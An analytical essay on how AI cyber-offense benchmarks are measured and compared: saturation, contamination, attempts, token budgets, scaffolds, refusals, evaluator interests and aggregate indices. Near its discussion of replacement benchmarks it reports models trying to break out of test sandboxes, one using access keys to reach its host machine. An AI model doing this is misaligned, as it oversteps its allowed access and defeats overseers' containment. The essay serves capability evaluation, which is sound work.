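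A benchmark saturates sooner when models get more attempts at each task. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, its chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A model that solved every Cybench task at that rate would therefore score about 96% on pass@30. A later model that solved every task on every attempt would score only about four points higher, although it would be ten times as reliable. Opus 4.6 reached 100% on pass@30 while its success rate per attempt was still 93%.

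That 93% was too low. Anthropic later found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, and in its April chart it raised Opus 4.6's score to 100% and Opus 4.5's to 89%. Anthropic had also cut the set from 37 tasks to 35 by then, so the grading errors may not account for the whole change. Because Opus 4.6's corrected score was already the maximum, Mythos Preview could not have beaten it on this test, although the two models were far apart on Anthropic's Firefox test.

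The 100% score covers only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. Anthropic left out the other five because of constraints in its infrastructure. A model that solved the 35 and failed those five would score 87.5% on the full set.

### Contamination

Solutions to many tests are on the internet, where developers collect much of their training data. Anthropic tries to remove such material but concedes that this is "not an exact science". For example, it suspected that contamination had inflated Opus 4.6's score of 99.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition.

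Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks for Cybench to limit overlap with models' training data. All the tasks came from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and almost half were newer than the training data of seven of the eight models tested. The researchers found minimal overlap between the tasks that models solved and their training data, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the newest training data and the highest score.

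This kind of protection expires. Opus 4.6's training data includes public web pages up to May 2025. By then, every Cybench competition was over and organisers had published detailed write-ups of the challenges. Zhang and colleagues had put their code, a solution script for each task and full records of their runs online nine months earlier. This openness lets other researchers check the benchmark but makes contamination more likely. It doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 memorised any solutions, and the scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from memory.

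Contamination can make the improvement between two models look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the old model solves 40 of them through skill. Its successor is no more skilled but has memorised the solutions to 30 tasks chosen at random. It solves those 30 and 40% of the other 70, which makes 58, so the score rises by 18 points with no gain in skill. A third model has memorised the same 30 tasks, but its skill has risen from 40% to 60%. It solves 72, which is 14 points more than the second model, although the real improvement was 20 points.

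CyberGym has the same problem, because all its vulnerabilities come from public projects that have since fixed them. A later version of ExploitBench uses recent vulnerabilities, which helps until developers train on data from after those vulnerabilities became public. Evaluators therefore have to check task dates against each new model's training data.

### Faulty tasks and the hidden maximum

When Wang and colleagues released CyberGym in June 2025, the best combinations of model and scaffold scored about 20%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, puts the best single model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4, at 17.9%. Ten months later, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. The peer-reviewed version of the CyberGym paper, published in 2026, still gives about 20% as the top score, so anyone who relied on it would have greatly overestimated how hard the test was for current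 models.

CyberGym scores then almost stopped rising. The security company TrendAI lists 83.8% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and 84.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private test of multi-step attacks, Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. In log-odds, the increase from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is 0.34 on CyScenarioBench and 0.05 on CyberGym.

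Scores can level off well below 100% if some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI calls this functional saturation. Because of problems such as incorrect task descriptions, even a perfect model could score higher only by luck, or not at all. Epoch AI estimates that the maximum score on CyberGym is 95% or lower because some task descriptions are too vague.

If the highest achievable score is c, below 100%, a score of p is corrected to p / c, and its log-odds become ln(p / (c − p)). The table shows this correction for CyberGym and ExploitGym at several possible values of c.

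| Benchmark | Assumed maximum | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 100% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 0.09 |
| CyberGym | 95% (Epoch AI) | 87.5% | 86.1% | 0.12 |
| CyberGym | 85% | 97.8% | 96.2% | 0.54 |
| ExploitGym | 100% | 17.5% | 13.4% | 0.32 |
| ExploitGym | 65% (Epoch AI) | 26.9% | 20.6% | 0.35 |
| ExploitGym | 50% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 0.39 |

Epoch AI's correction widens the gap on CyberGym only from 1.3 points to 1.4, so the two models still look about equal. If the maximum score were 85%, the difference in log-odds would be six times as large as without a correction, but it would still come from the same 20 or so tasks.

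ExploitGym's maximum is lower because many of its vulnerabilities may not allow an attacker to run their own code. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60–70% allowed this with the standard defences off. Epoch AI assumed a maximum of 65%, or about 584 of the 898 tasks, and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. This is plausible because both models in the table score far below even the lowest assumed maximum, so the correction raises both by nearly the same amount. A rough estimate of the maximum is good enough when scores are low, but the conclusion can depend on the estimate when scores are near the maximum.

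There is also evidence that CyberGym's maximum achievable score is higher than Epoch AI thinks. In August 2026, TrendAI claimed a score more than 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, which would be over 96.5%. If the claim is right, some of the vague tasks can be solved, and the models' plateau at around 84% is due both to how they work on the test and to faults in it. However, TrendAI is a vendor promoting its own product, and the score isn't for a model alone. TrendAI credits the system around the model, and 30% of its solutions involved no calls to a language model. Google's automated testing originally found CyberGym's vulnerabilities, so ordinary software can probably find some of them again.

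### Big steps that are hard to trust

A rise from 95% to 98% is larger in log-odds (0.95) than a rise from 40% to 60% (0.81). The first rise cuts failures by 60%, and the second cuts them by a third.

But there is much less evidence behind the larger step. On a test of 100 tasks it depends on three tasks, compared with 20 for the smaller one. The standard error of the log-odds, a measure of how much they vary by chance, is roughly

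1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

for n tasks and a success rate of p. Combining the errors of the two scores gives 0.95 ± 0.85 for the rise from 95% to 98%, and 0.81 ± 0.29 for the rise from 40% to 60%. The first could easily be luck and the second almost certainly isn't. (This treats the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the models task by task would usually narrow both margins.)

Faulty tasks also distort the comparison. If two of the 100 tasks are impossible, the newer model has solved every solvable task, and its log-odds are infinite once those two are excluded. If the grading is faulty instead, the older model may have solved the three extra tasks too without getting credit. Repeating the runs reduces noise but fixes neither problem. Someone has to read the failed attempts and check whether the task or the model caused each failure.

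### Tests that are too hard

A test can also miss progress when every model fails it. Anthropic reports that none of the pre-Opus 4.6 models tested on ExploitBench gained any control inside V8's sandbox. The test therefore could not have registered any improvement among those models at that stage of the exploit or later ones.

Long attacks are especially prone to this problem. If an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step must succeed independently of the others, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps completes the whole attack less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it completes about 3% of attempts, at 95% about 19%, and at 98% about 52%. With ten attempts per model, the 80% model would almost certainly score zero, and the 90% model probably would too. The 95% model would probably succeed once or twice, so steady progress would look like a sudden breakthrough.

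A score of 0 out of 10 is also weak evidence that a model has no ability, because a model with a true success rate of 26% still has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row.

Partial credit is the usual remedy, and Cybench shows that it can distinguish models that solve the same share of tasks. In the 2024 results, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22b and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved 7.5% of the tasks, but they scored 20.5%, 15.2% and 11.7% on the smaller questions within each task. Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview tied at 10% on whole tasks, but o1-preview led by ten percentage points on the smaller questions.

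Counting whole tasks solved and counting the smaller questions answered within them can rank models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more whole tasks than o1-preview but answered slightly fewer of the smaller questions. In one example, GPT-4o recovered the flag after wrongly answering which file contained a vulnerability. So partial credit is useful for detecting progress at the low end of a test, but less useful for predicting which model will complete the task first.

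### Why the old tests survive

If these problems are so well known, why do saturated benchmarks still appear in reports and on leaderboards?

One reason is that a long record of results is hard to replace. AISI has CTF results for models going back to November 2022. A new test has no past results until somebody runs the old models on it, and it may be so hard that most of them score zero. AISI divides its tasks into levels of difficulty, so the harder levels can extend the record after the easier ones saturate, but its suite of narrow tasks is now close to saturation as well.

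Old tests are also cheap to run. Princeton HAL paid between $0.48 and $266 per model to run all 40 Cybench tasks. For eight of the nine models, that was less than the average cost of one ExploitBench run with Mythos Preview.

Comparability also keeps older benchmarks in use. Developers want to report a test that their competitors have reported, and people who compile results want one with results for many models. TakeOverBench chose Cybench for its focus on security, its nearly 100 citations and its active leaderboard. Those reasons are sensible, but they favour benchmarks that have been around long enough to saturate. TakeOverBench's Cybench entry had gone six months without an update and still listed Sonnet 4.5 as the top model.

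A test that no longer separates the best models can still be useful for weaker ones. Anthropic kept Cybench in its February 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus 4.6. Such a test can show when a cheap model, or one that anyone can download, reaches the level that the best models reached a year earlier, which may matter to defenders as much as which model is best.

Testers who work at the frontier find older benchmarks less useful. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which uses AI agents to attack its customers' systems to find weaknesses. Slater said Armadin had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Its agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks.

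I would discount that verdict somewhat. Armadin had used extra training and human expertise, so its results don't show that the models on sale at the time had saturated those tests. Opus 4.5, released in that quarter, still failed about one Cybench attempt in ten on Anthropic's corrected figures, and CyberGym scores could still rise until at least April. ExploitBench and ExploitGym did not yet exist. But Slater was right about where the scores were heading. Axios quotes a similar warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

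Companies are developing replacement benchmarks. Irregular released one in late June that tests whether models can run code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. The security company Wiz and Vals AI have been developing tests of similar skills. On Vals AI's CyberBench v1.1, which covers finding and repairing vulnerabilities, the top nine entries were within six points of each other as of 5 November 2026, with the leader at 80.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at $0.13 per test, was less than two points behind GPT-6 Sol, at $1.34. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the cheaper models are really that good at this work or whether this test is also approaching a hidden maximum score.

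Slater wants tests that cover longer attacks in environments resembling real company systems, and that measure the effort and cost of success. Such tests are harder to run safely. He told Axios that models increasingly try to break out of their isolated test environments, and that Armadin had seen one try to use available access keys to reach the cloud machine it was running on.

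## How much do test conditions and the choice of evaluator change the result?

Two testers can give the same model the same tasks and publish different scores. They may allow different numbers of attempts or amounts of text, supply different tools and hints, or use a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. The step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is an example. All the figures below come from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, which includes results from AISI and Irregular.

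| Test | What the score counts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 cyber ranges | Ranges completed at least once in 16 attempts | 73% | 93% | 1.3 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Scenarios solved at least once | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.4 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | 9% | 26% | 2.9 |
| AISI's expert CTF tasks | Tasks solved at least once in 5 attempts | 71.4% | 90.5% | 1.3 |
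| AISI's expert CTF tasks | Average success rate | 52.4% | 66.7% | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 scores either 1.4 or 2.9 times as high as its predecessor on CyScenarioBench, depending only on how Irregular counts successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, the same number as GPT-5.5. That count shows no progress, although Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol slightly stronger overall.

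### One name, several measurements

OpenAI runs 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 web applications because it had trouble moving the other six to its own infrastructure. The larger difference between CVE-Bench setups is how much the model is told. The "one-day" mode gives the model a description of the vulnerability, while the "zero-day" mode gives it only a general description of the goal. (The vulnerabilities are public in both modes, so "zero-day" refers only to the instructions.) OpenAI uses the zero-day mode and also withholds the source code, so the model has to probe the application from outside. Another developer's model could therefore score higher in the one-day mode and still be weaker than OpenAI's.

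OpenAI's CTF results are hard to compare over time. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, covers more than 100 public puzzles at high-school, college and professional level, while the GPT-5.5 card covers only the professional ones. Epoch AI also separates scores from the "original" set-up, which OpenAI used up to o3, from scores from the "refactored" one, which it used from GPT-5 onwards. Yet the GPT-5 card charts o3 next to GPT-5 without mentioning any change, and o3 scores highest at the professional level. That comparison is fair if OpenAI reran o3 for the chart, but not if it reused the score from the old set-up.

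OpenAI's cyber ranges have changed too, from two scenarios before GPT-5 to five for GPT-5 and 15 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI also raised the number of attempts at the easier scenarios from 16 to 30. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, had failed one of these scenarios in all 16 of its original attempts, but with 30 attempts it succeeded once. A system with a true success rate of one in 30 has a 42% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and a 64% chance in 30, so more attempts alone can improve its result.

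By GPT-5.5, OpenAI had returned to 16 attempts per scenario. On this measure, GPT-5.4 scored 73% and the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80%, because GPT-5.4 failed one scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. A model that solves a scenario in one attempt out of ten will fail all 16 attempts about 19% of the time, so the lower score could easily have been bad luck.

### Many attempts at each task

If every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

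pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

OpenAI reports its CTF results as pass@12. The table shows how this metric affects the scores of two models, one of which succeeds three times as often per attempt as the other.

| | One attempt | pass@5 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 41% | 72% |
| Stronger model | 30% | 83% | 99% |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

At pass@12, most of the difference disappears if all the tasks are equally hard for a given model. But real test suites mix tasks that a model nearly always solves with tasks it never will. Suppose the weaker model always solves 10% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the stronger one always solves 30% and never solves the rest. Their pass@12 scores are then 10% and 30%, the same as their average success rates, so the threefold difference remains.

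AISI's results are somewhere between these extremes. If GPT-5.5 had a 66.7% chance of solving each expert task on any one attempt, its pass@5 would be 99.6%, but AISI measured 90.5%. For GPT-5.4, the same formula gives 97.6%, and AISI measured 71.4%. The gap between the models was wider at pass@5 (19 points) than on single attempts (14 points), so more attempts don't always hide progress. However, AISI's margins of error, between 13 and 20 points on each score, are too wide to make much of that difference. A pass@k score with a large k mostly shows how many tasks a model can solve at all, while pass@1 also reflects how reliably it solves them.

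OpenAI's scoring rule is also ambiguous. The company runs each CTF task 16 times and reports pass@12 over "the best set of rollouts", a phrase that neither system card defines. If a model solves a task once in 16 runs, a random selection of 12 runs includes the success 75% of the time, while the best 12 always include it.

Which measure matters more depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker practising on their own copy of a program can discard eleven failed attempts and use the one that works, but on someone else's network each failure may raise an alarm. One reason OpenAI gives for reporting pass@1 on CVE-Bench is that defenders may look for repeated attempts to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

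### Tokens and money

The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task, including its own reasoning. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on CTF tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. At these budgets, all ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which had levelled off at a high score. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's April tests.

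The threshold for "still improving" is low, though. The researchers applied the label to any model whose score rose over the last doubling of the token budget at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase, which is 0.3 points for the doubling. They ran each model five times on The Last Ones, so one extra step out of 32 in a single run raises the average by 0.6 points, about twice what the label requires. The scores had not clearly reached a ceiling, but the label gives little indication of how much another 100 million tokens would add.

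AISI reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so a test with a small budget can understate a newer model's lead. A small budget may also exaggerate the lead by cutting off an older model that was about to succeed, because newer models needed fewer tokens for the CTF tasks they could solve. The researchers recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which would reveal both effects.

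AISI measures time horizons with a much smaller budget, 2.5 million tokens per task. It chose this cap to keep results comparable over time, and because without it the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Its estimate for Sonnet 4.5, an 80% success rate on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, applies only at that budget and with AISI's simple scaffold. AISI says this understates what models can do.

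Models given the same number of tokens can differ widely in cost. *How good is Mythos?* replotted AISI's results on The Last Ones by estimated cost. At the prices it used, 100 million tokens of GPT-5.5 cost about as much as 20 to 25 million tokens of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview checkpoint completed almost the same average number of steps at 100 million tokens each, so GPT-5.5 would have been ahead at equal cost. Matching the cost of Mythos Preview's full 100 million tokens would have taken 400 to 500 million tokens of GPT-5.5, far more than AISI tested.

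Price per token can also be misleading, because a more reliable model wastes less money on failed attempts. Irregular found that the cost per success on CyScenarioBench fell by a factor of 2.7 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The average success rate rose by a factor of 2.9, so the cost per attempt probably stayed about the same and nearly all of the saving came from fewer failures.

Whether to compare models at equal tokens or equal cost depends on the purpose. AISI's researchers point out that results at large budgets are informative about well-funded attackers, and results at small budgets about attackers with little money.

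### Scaffolds and hints

OpenAI and an outside evaluator reached different conclusions about GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI found it comparable to o3 on CTF puzzles and on cyber ranges, where GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios unaided. Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular, gave the model 50 turns per challenge and tried to bring out its full ability. The firm found a clear improvement, with GPT-5 solving several challenges that o3 had failed, though none of the four hardest.

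The most favourable assessment of GPT-5 came from XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a customer's systems). In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported that GPT-5 raised their agent's score on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79% and that the agent hacked nearly twice as many real targets in the same time. They credited XBOW's platform, which gives the model tools designed for language models and splits the work among specialised agents directed by a coordinator.

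De Moor and Ziegler's results are good evidence that GPT-5 was a better model for XBOW's purposes than the ones it replaced, but they don't show how much the platform added, or that OpenAI was wrong about the step from o3 to GPT-5. The earlier 55% came from a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models in the same platform, not from o3. De Moor and Ziegler give no score for GPT-5 on that benchmark without the platform.

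OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-5 could have scored higher with a different scaffold. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini beat the full model on the cyber ranges, and OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model typically produced shorter solutions. If a model stops too early, a scaffold that keeps it working could raise its score without making it more skilled.

The reminders in ExploitBench, or "nudges", are meant to do this, but Mythos Preview did slightly worse with them. For its index, Epoch AI takes each model's better result on each vulnerability from its runs with and without reminders. This gives models a second chance, which helps inconsistent models most. Mythos Preview's scores came from the benchmark's website instead of the full records, so it may not have benefited in the same way.

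Hints about the attack change the result much more than a reminder to keep going does. OpenAI also ran its five range scenarios with a rough plan for reaching the goal. GPT-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario without the plan and four with it, although it solved some of the four only a few times. With a plan, the test mostly measures whether the model can carry out an attack that someone else worked out.

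### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block some of the requests the models would still answer. A test of the public version therefore measures the effect of these safeguards as well as the model's ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cyber work, such as developing chains of exploits, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security professionals, responded to 95%.

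OpenAI also offers defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters, and that version responded to only 2% of requests. Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all of the refusals in this test must have come from the model's own training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained further to refuse less and to get better at finding zero-days and building exploit chains. If it scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark, the gain could come from either change.

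Evaluators who want to measure ability need a version with fewer refusals. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave one to AISI and to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), alongside a checkpoint representative of the launch version. CAISI's experts worked with the launch versions and switched to the less restricted one when they met a refusal. An academic with an ordinary account can test only the public versions. If a new model has stricter safeguards than the old one, those tests could show a decline in hacking ability even though the underlying ability had risen.

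The less restricted version is the right one for finding out what a model can do. As long as the safeguards hold, its results overstate what an ordinary user can get from the model.

### Two scores for Mythos Preview at AISI

Mythos Preview's score on the expert CTF tasks fell from 73% to 68.6% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5. Neither AISI's April report nor its May report on time horizons explains the drop.

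GPT-5.5's score also changed. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's result as 66.7%, the second-highest of any model, presumably behind Mythos Preview. In the later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, ahead of Mythos Preview.

This may reflect a difference of only a few attempts. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, and all of these percentages fit a set of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts. If so, Mythos Preview went from about 77 successes to 72, and GPT-5.5 went from 70 to 75. Repeating the test could easily change the results by that much. AISI's own margin of error for GPT-5.5's 66.7% was almost 16 points. AISI may also have changed the tasks or corrected the grading. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain the lower score, because it did better than the early one on AISI's ranges.

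GPT-5.5's record on The Last Ones varies even more between reports. OpenAI's system card reports one complete run out of ten, *How good is Mythos?* reports two, and AISI's May report gives three. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview had three, so it appears either three times as successful as GPT-5.5 or just as successful, depending on the report.

### Who runs the test

| Evaluator | Access to models | Interest in the result | What others can check |
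|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything they build, before release and with fewer refusals | Want to look capable to customers and safe to governments | Scores and a description of the method; seldom the private tasks |
| Government institutes | Unreleased versions that developers agree to share | Nothing to sell, but they need developers' cooperation | AISI publishes scores, budgets and numbers of runs |
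| Academics | Mostly public models | Want others to use their benchmark | Often the tasks and code |
| Security firms | Public models; some get early access | Sell testing, training environments or security products | Often only a chart or summary |

The best argument for developer-run tests is that nobody else can test a model as early or as thoroughly. In an internal test called VulnLMP, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including browsers, for several days at a time, following many leads in parallel. The model found credible memory-safety vulnerabilities but never produced a complete working exploit. This result shows the limits of its ability better than the cyber ranges, where it passed 14 of 15 scenarios, or the CTF puzzles, which it saturated. An outsider with a public account and a modest budget could hardly have run such a test.

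Developers probably also know best how to get good results from their own models. On ExploitBench, for example, GPT-5.5 ran its own code only in OpenAI's scaffold. With GPT-5, however, Pattern Labs found progress that OpenAI had missed in its own tests. To its credit, OpenAI published that finding in the same system card as its own, less impressive results.

It is hard to guess the direction of any bias in a developer's own tests, because a high score helps sell the model to security companies but may also oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards. A more definite problem is that the developer decides which tests to run and which results to publish. OpenAI used VulnLMP as part of its case that GPT-5.5 fell short of the company's highest risk level, and outsiders can't repeat that test.

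External evaluators reduce this problem, but they rarely escape the developer's influence entirely. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CTF challenges and on a vulnerability discovery benchmark, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they used the model themselves. This qualification is important because CAISI has no commercial interest in the model, but OpenAI's system card reports it in two sentences, without numbers. Academics avoid some of this dependence when they test public models, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym both relied on Anthropic to run the tests on Mythos Preview, a restricted model.

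Security firms have practical experience that the other evaluators may lack, but they also have commercial interests. Irregular works with the AI developers whose models it grades, and it needs their cooperation to get access to those models before release. AISLE, the start-up that made the claim about small open models, may gain if customers decide they don't need a restricted one. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, calls a model "a brain without a body" in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, and XBOW has an obvious interest in the idea that a model needs a platform like its own.

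The other security vendors in that article also found that the models worked best alongside experienced researchers. They sell that kind of expertise, but that doesn't make them wrong. The lead developer of curl, who was not selling a security product, also had to weed out false alarms from Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks reported a false-positive rate of about 30% across its products, which fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. Its headline figure of 75 bugs, compared with the usual 5 to 10 a month, is nearly useless for comparing models because it pools results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and doesn't show how much extra effort went into the search.

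Commercial interests are most harmful when nobody else can repeat the test. Bugcrowd has a reason to want developers to care about ExploitBench scores because it provides training environments, but sceptics can rerun that benchmark on any public model. XBOW's benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check its jump from 55% to 79% in the same way.

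## Can many tests be combined into one trend?

Few cyber benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Cybench went from hard to useless in about eighteen months, and ExploitBench is too difficult to show much about models older than Claude Opus 4.6. To get around this, some researchers put the scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Others sort tasks by how long they take people and track the length of task that models can complete.

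### One scale for many benchmarks

Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different exams. If enough students sit both exams, a statistical model can estimate which was harder and place everyone on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Its authors work at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Epoch AI uses the approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

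The method gives each AI model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It predicts the score with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful, because adding ten points to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

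For a score of p, the formula can also be written with log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

Dividing a model's gain in log-odds on a benchmark by that benchmark's slope gives its gain in ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, they would take about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates similar models better but saturates sooner.

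Some benchmarks also influence a model's estimated ability more than others. As ability changes, the predicted score p changes at a rate of α · p · (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% or 100%. When the software minimises squared errors, a benchmark's influence is roughly proportional to the square of this rate. With equal slopes (α), a test on which a model scores 98% has less than a hundredth of the influence of one on which it scores 50%.

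The index gives saturated tests little weight, so nobody has to remove them. Mythos Preview averaged 62% of the capabilities in ExploitBench and scored 87.5% on CyberGym after Epoch AI's correction. If the two tests had equal slopes, ExploitBench would count four to five times as much as CyberGym in the estimate of the model's ability. *How good is Mythos?* took a median, which counts every test equally, so the two methods could produce different results from the same scores.

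### The cyber version

The general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI built a separate Cyber-ECI, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. It added 34 cyber benchmarks to the general collection and fitted every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. It then held the difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculated each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. A model needs results on at least two cyber benchmarks to get a Cyber-ECI score.

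This procedure can't show whether cyber skills are improving faster than other skills. If they were, the joint fit would mostly turn the extra speed into steeper slopes for the cyber benchmarks, and the cyber index would still rise at about the general pace. Epoch AI warns readers not to use the index for long-term comparisons between fields. The index can reveal a one-off jump, such as Mythos Preview's estimated seven-month lead over the trend. Stretching the scale would multiply the model's lead in index points and the yearly trend by the same factor, so the lead in months would stay the same.

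The first version, from June 2026, used about fifteen benchmarks. The rise to 34 may be mostly due to a different way of counting. The June list has 15 headings, but four of them cover several tests: AISI's four tiers of CTF tasks, AISI's two ranges, two versions of OpenAI's CTF test and OpenAI's 15 ranges. Counting each of those tests separately brings the total to 34.

Whether Epoch AI enters a benchmark whole or in parts could affect the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight in their method, although the tasks and answers are the same. Epoch AI enters AISI's four tiers separately. If it also enters OpenAI's ranges separately, they make up almost half of the entries, each with a single scenario.

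The cyber index also relies more on results published by developers than the general index does. Developers might publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI limits this risk in the general index by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, but it took all the scores for the June cyber index from other organisations' publications, including many system cards. Some of those tests can't be used to compare developers. OpenAI's ranges, for example, rank only OpenAI's models, so comparing them with Anthropic's requires tests that both companies' models have taken.

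Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting in the general index. On average, models' abilities came out 0.12 units higher (on the paper's original scale) on benchmarks that at least one big developer had reported than on the others. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress and could easily be due to chance. The result may not hold for cyber tests, where far fewer scores come from anyone other than the big developers.

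### How far one benchmark can move the index

Suppose a model scores 60% on each of two cyber tests, both with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Its estimated ability is 150 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.1, or about 154. It then scores 80% on a newly published third test with the same difficulty and slope. The ability estimate that best fits all three scores is about 157, which predicts a score of 66.7% on each test. The estimate has risen by nearly three points, although the model has not changed. At 14 points a year, that is about two and a half months of progress.

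In a real index, the new scores also change the estimated difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks, and so the estimated abilities of models that never took the new test. Ho and colleagues measured the overall effect on the general index by refitting it 100 times, leaving out a random part of the benchmarks each time. With all the benchmarks, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. In 95% of the refits, the figure was between 0.43 and 0.64. A lead of seven months at 0.55 units a year would be six months at 0.64 and nine months at 0.43.

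That trend is fairly robust, but one model's lead in one field is less so. The cyber index has fewer benchmarks. Four of them account for much of Mythos Preview's lead, and two of those, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were only weeks old in June. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because most models score so low on them that it is hard to tell where the curve rises. If it did so here, the index would overrate a model that did well on the new tests.

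The width of Epoch AI's intervals reflects part of this problem. Epoch AI calculates them by repeatedly redrawing each model's benchmark results at random, so that some drop out and others count twice. Mythos Preview's interval was much wider than GPT-5.5's, probably because its results varied more from test to test. The intervals don't account for kinds of test that the index lacks, such as an unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities in source code.

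### How time horizons work

The other method measures difficulty in human working time. METR, a research non-profit, developed it for software tasks. Experts first do the tasks against the clock, or estimate how long they would need. Researchers then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures, since models usually fail more often as tasks get longer. A typical curve has the same shape as the one in the capabilities index:

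chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln H − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task and H is the time horizon at 50% success. The slope β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% success is H / 4^(1/β). If a model's 50% horizon is three hours, its 80% horizon is 45 minutes when β is 1 and about 11 minutes when β is 0.5.

The last step is to plot the best models' horizons against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. An 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% one, but both should double at the same rate if β is the same for every model. In November 2025, AISI found a doubling time of 8 months at both success rates.

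*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early attempt to measure cyber time horizons. It used five benchmarks with tasks that take people from half a second to 25 hours. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about six minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every five months.

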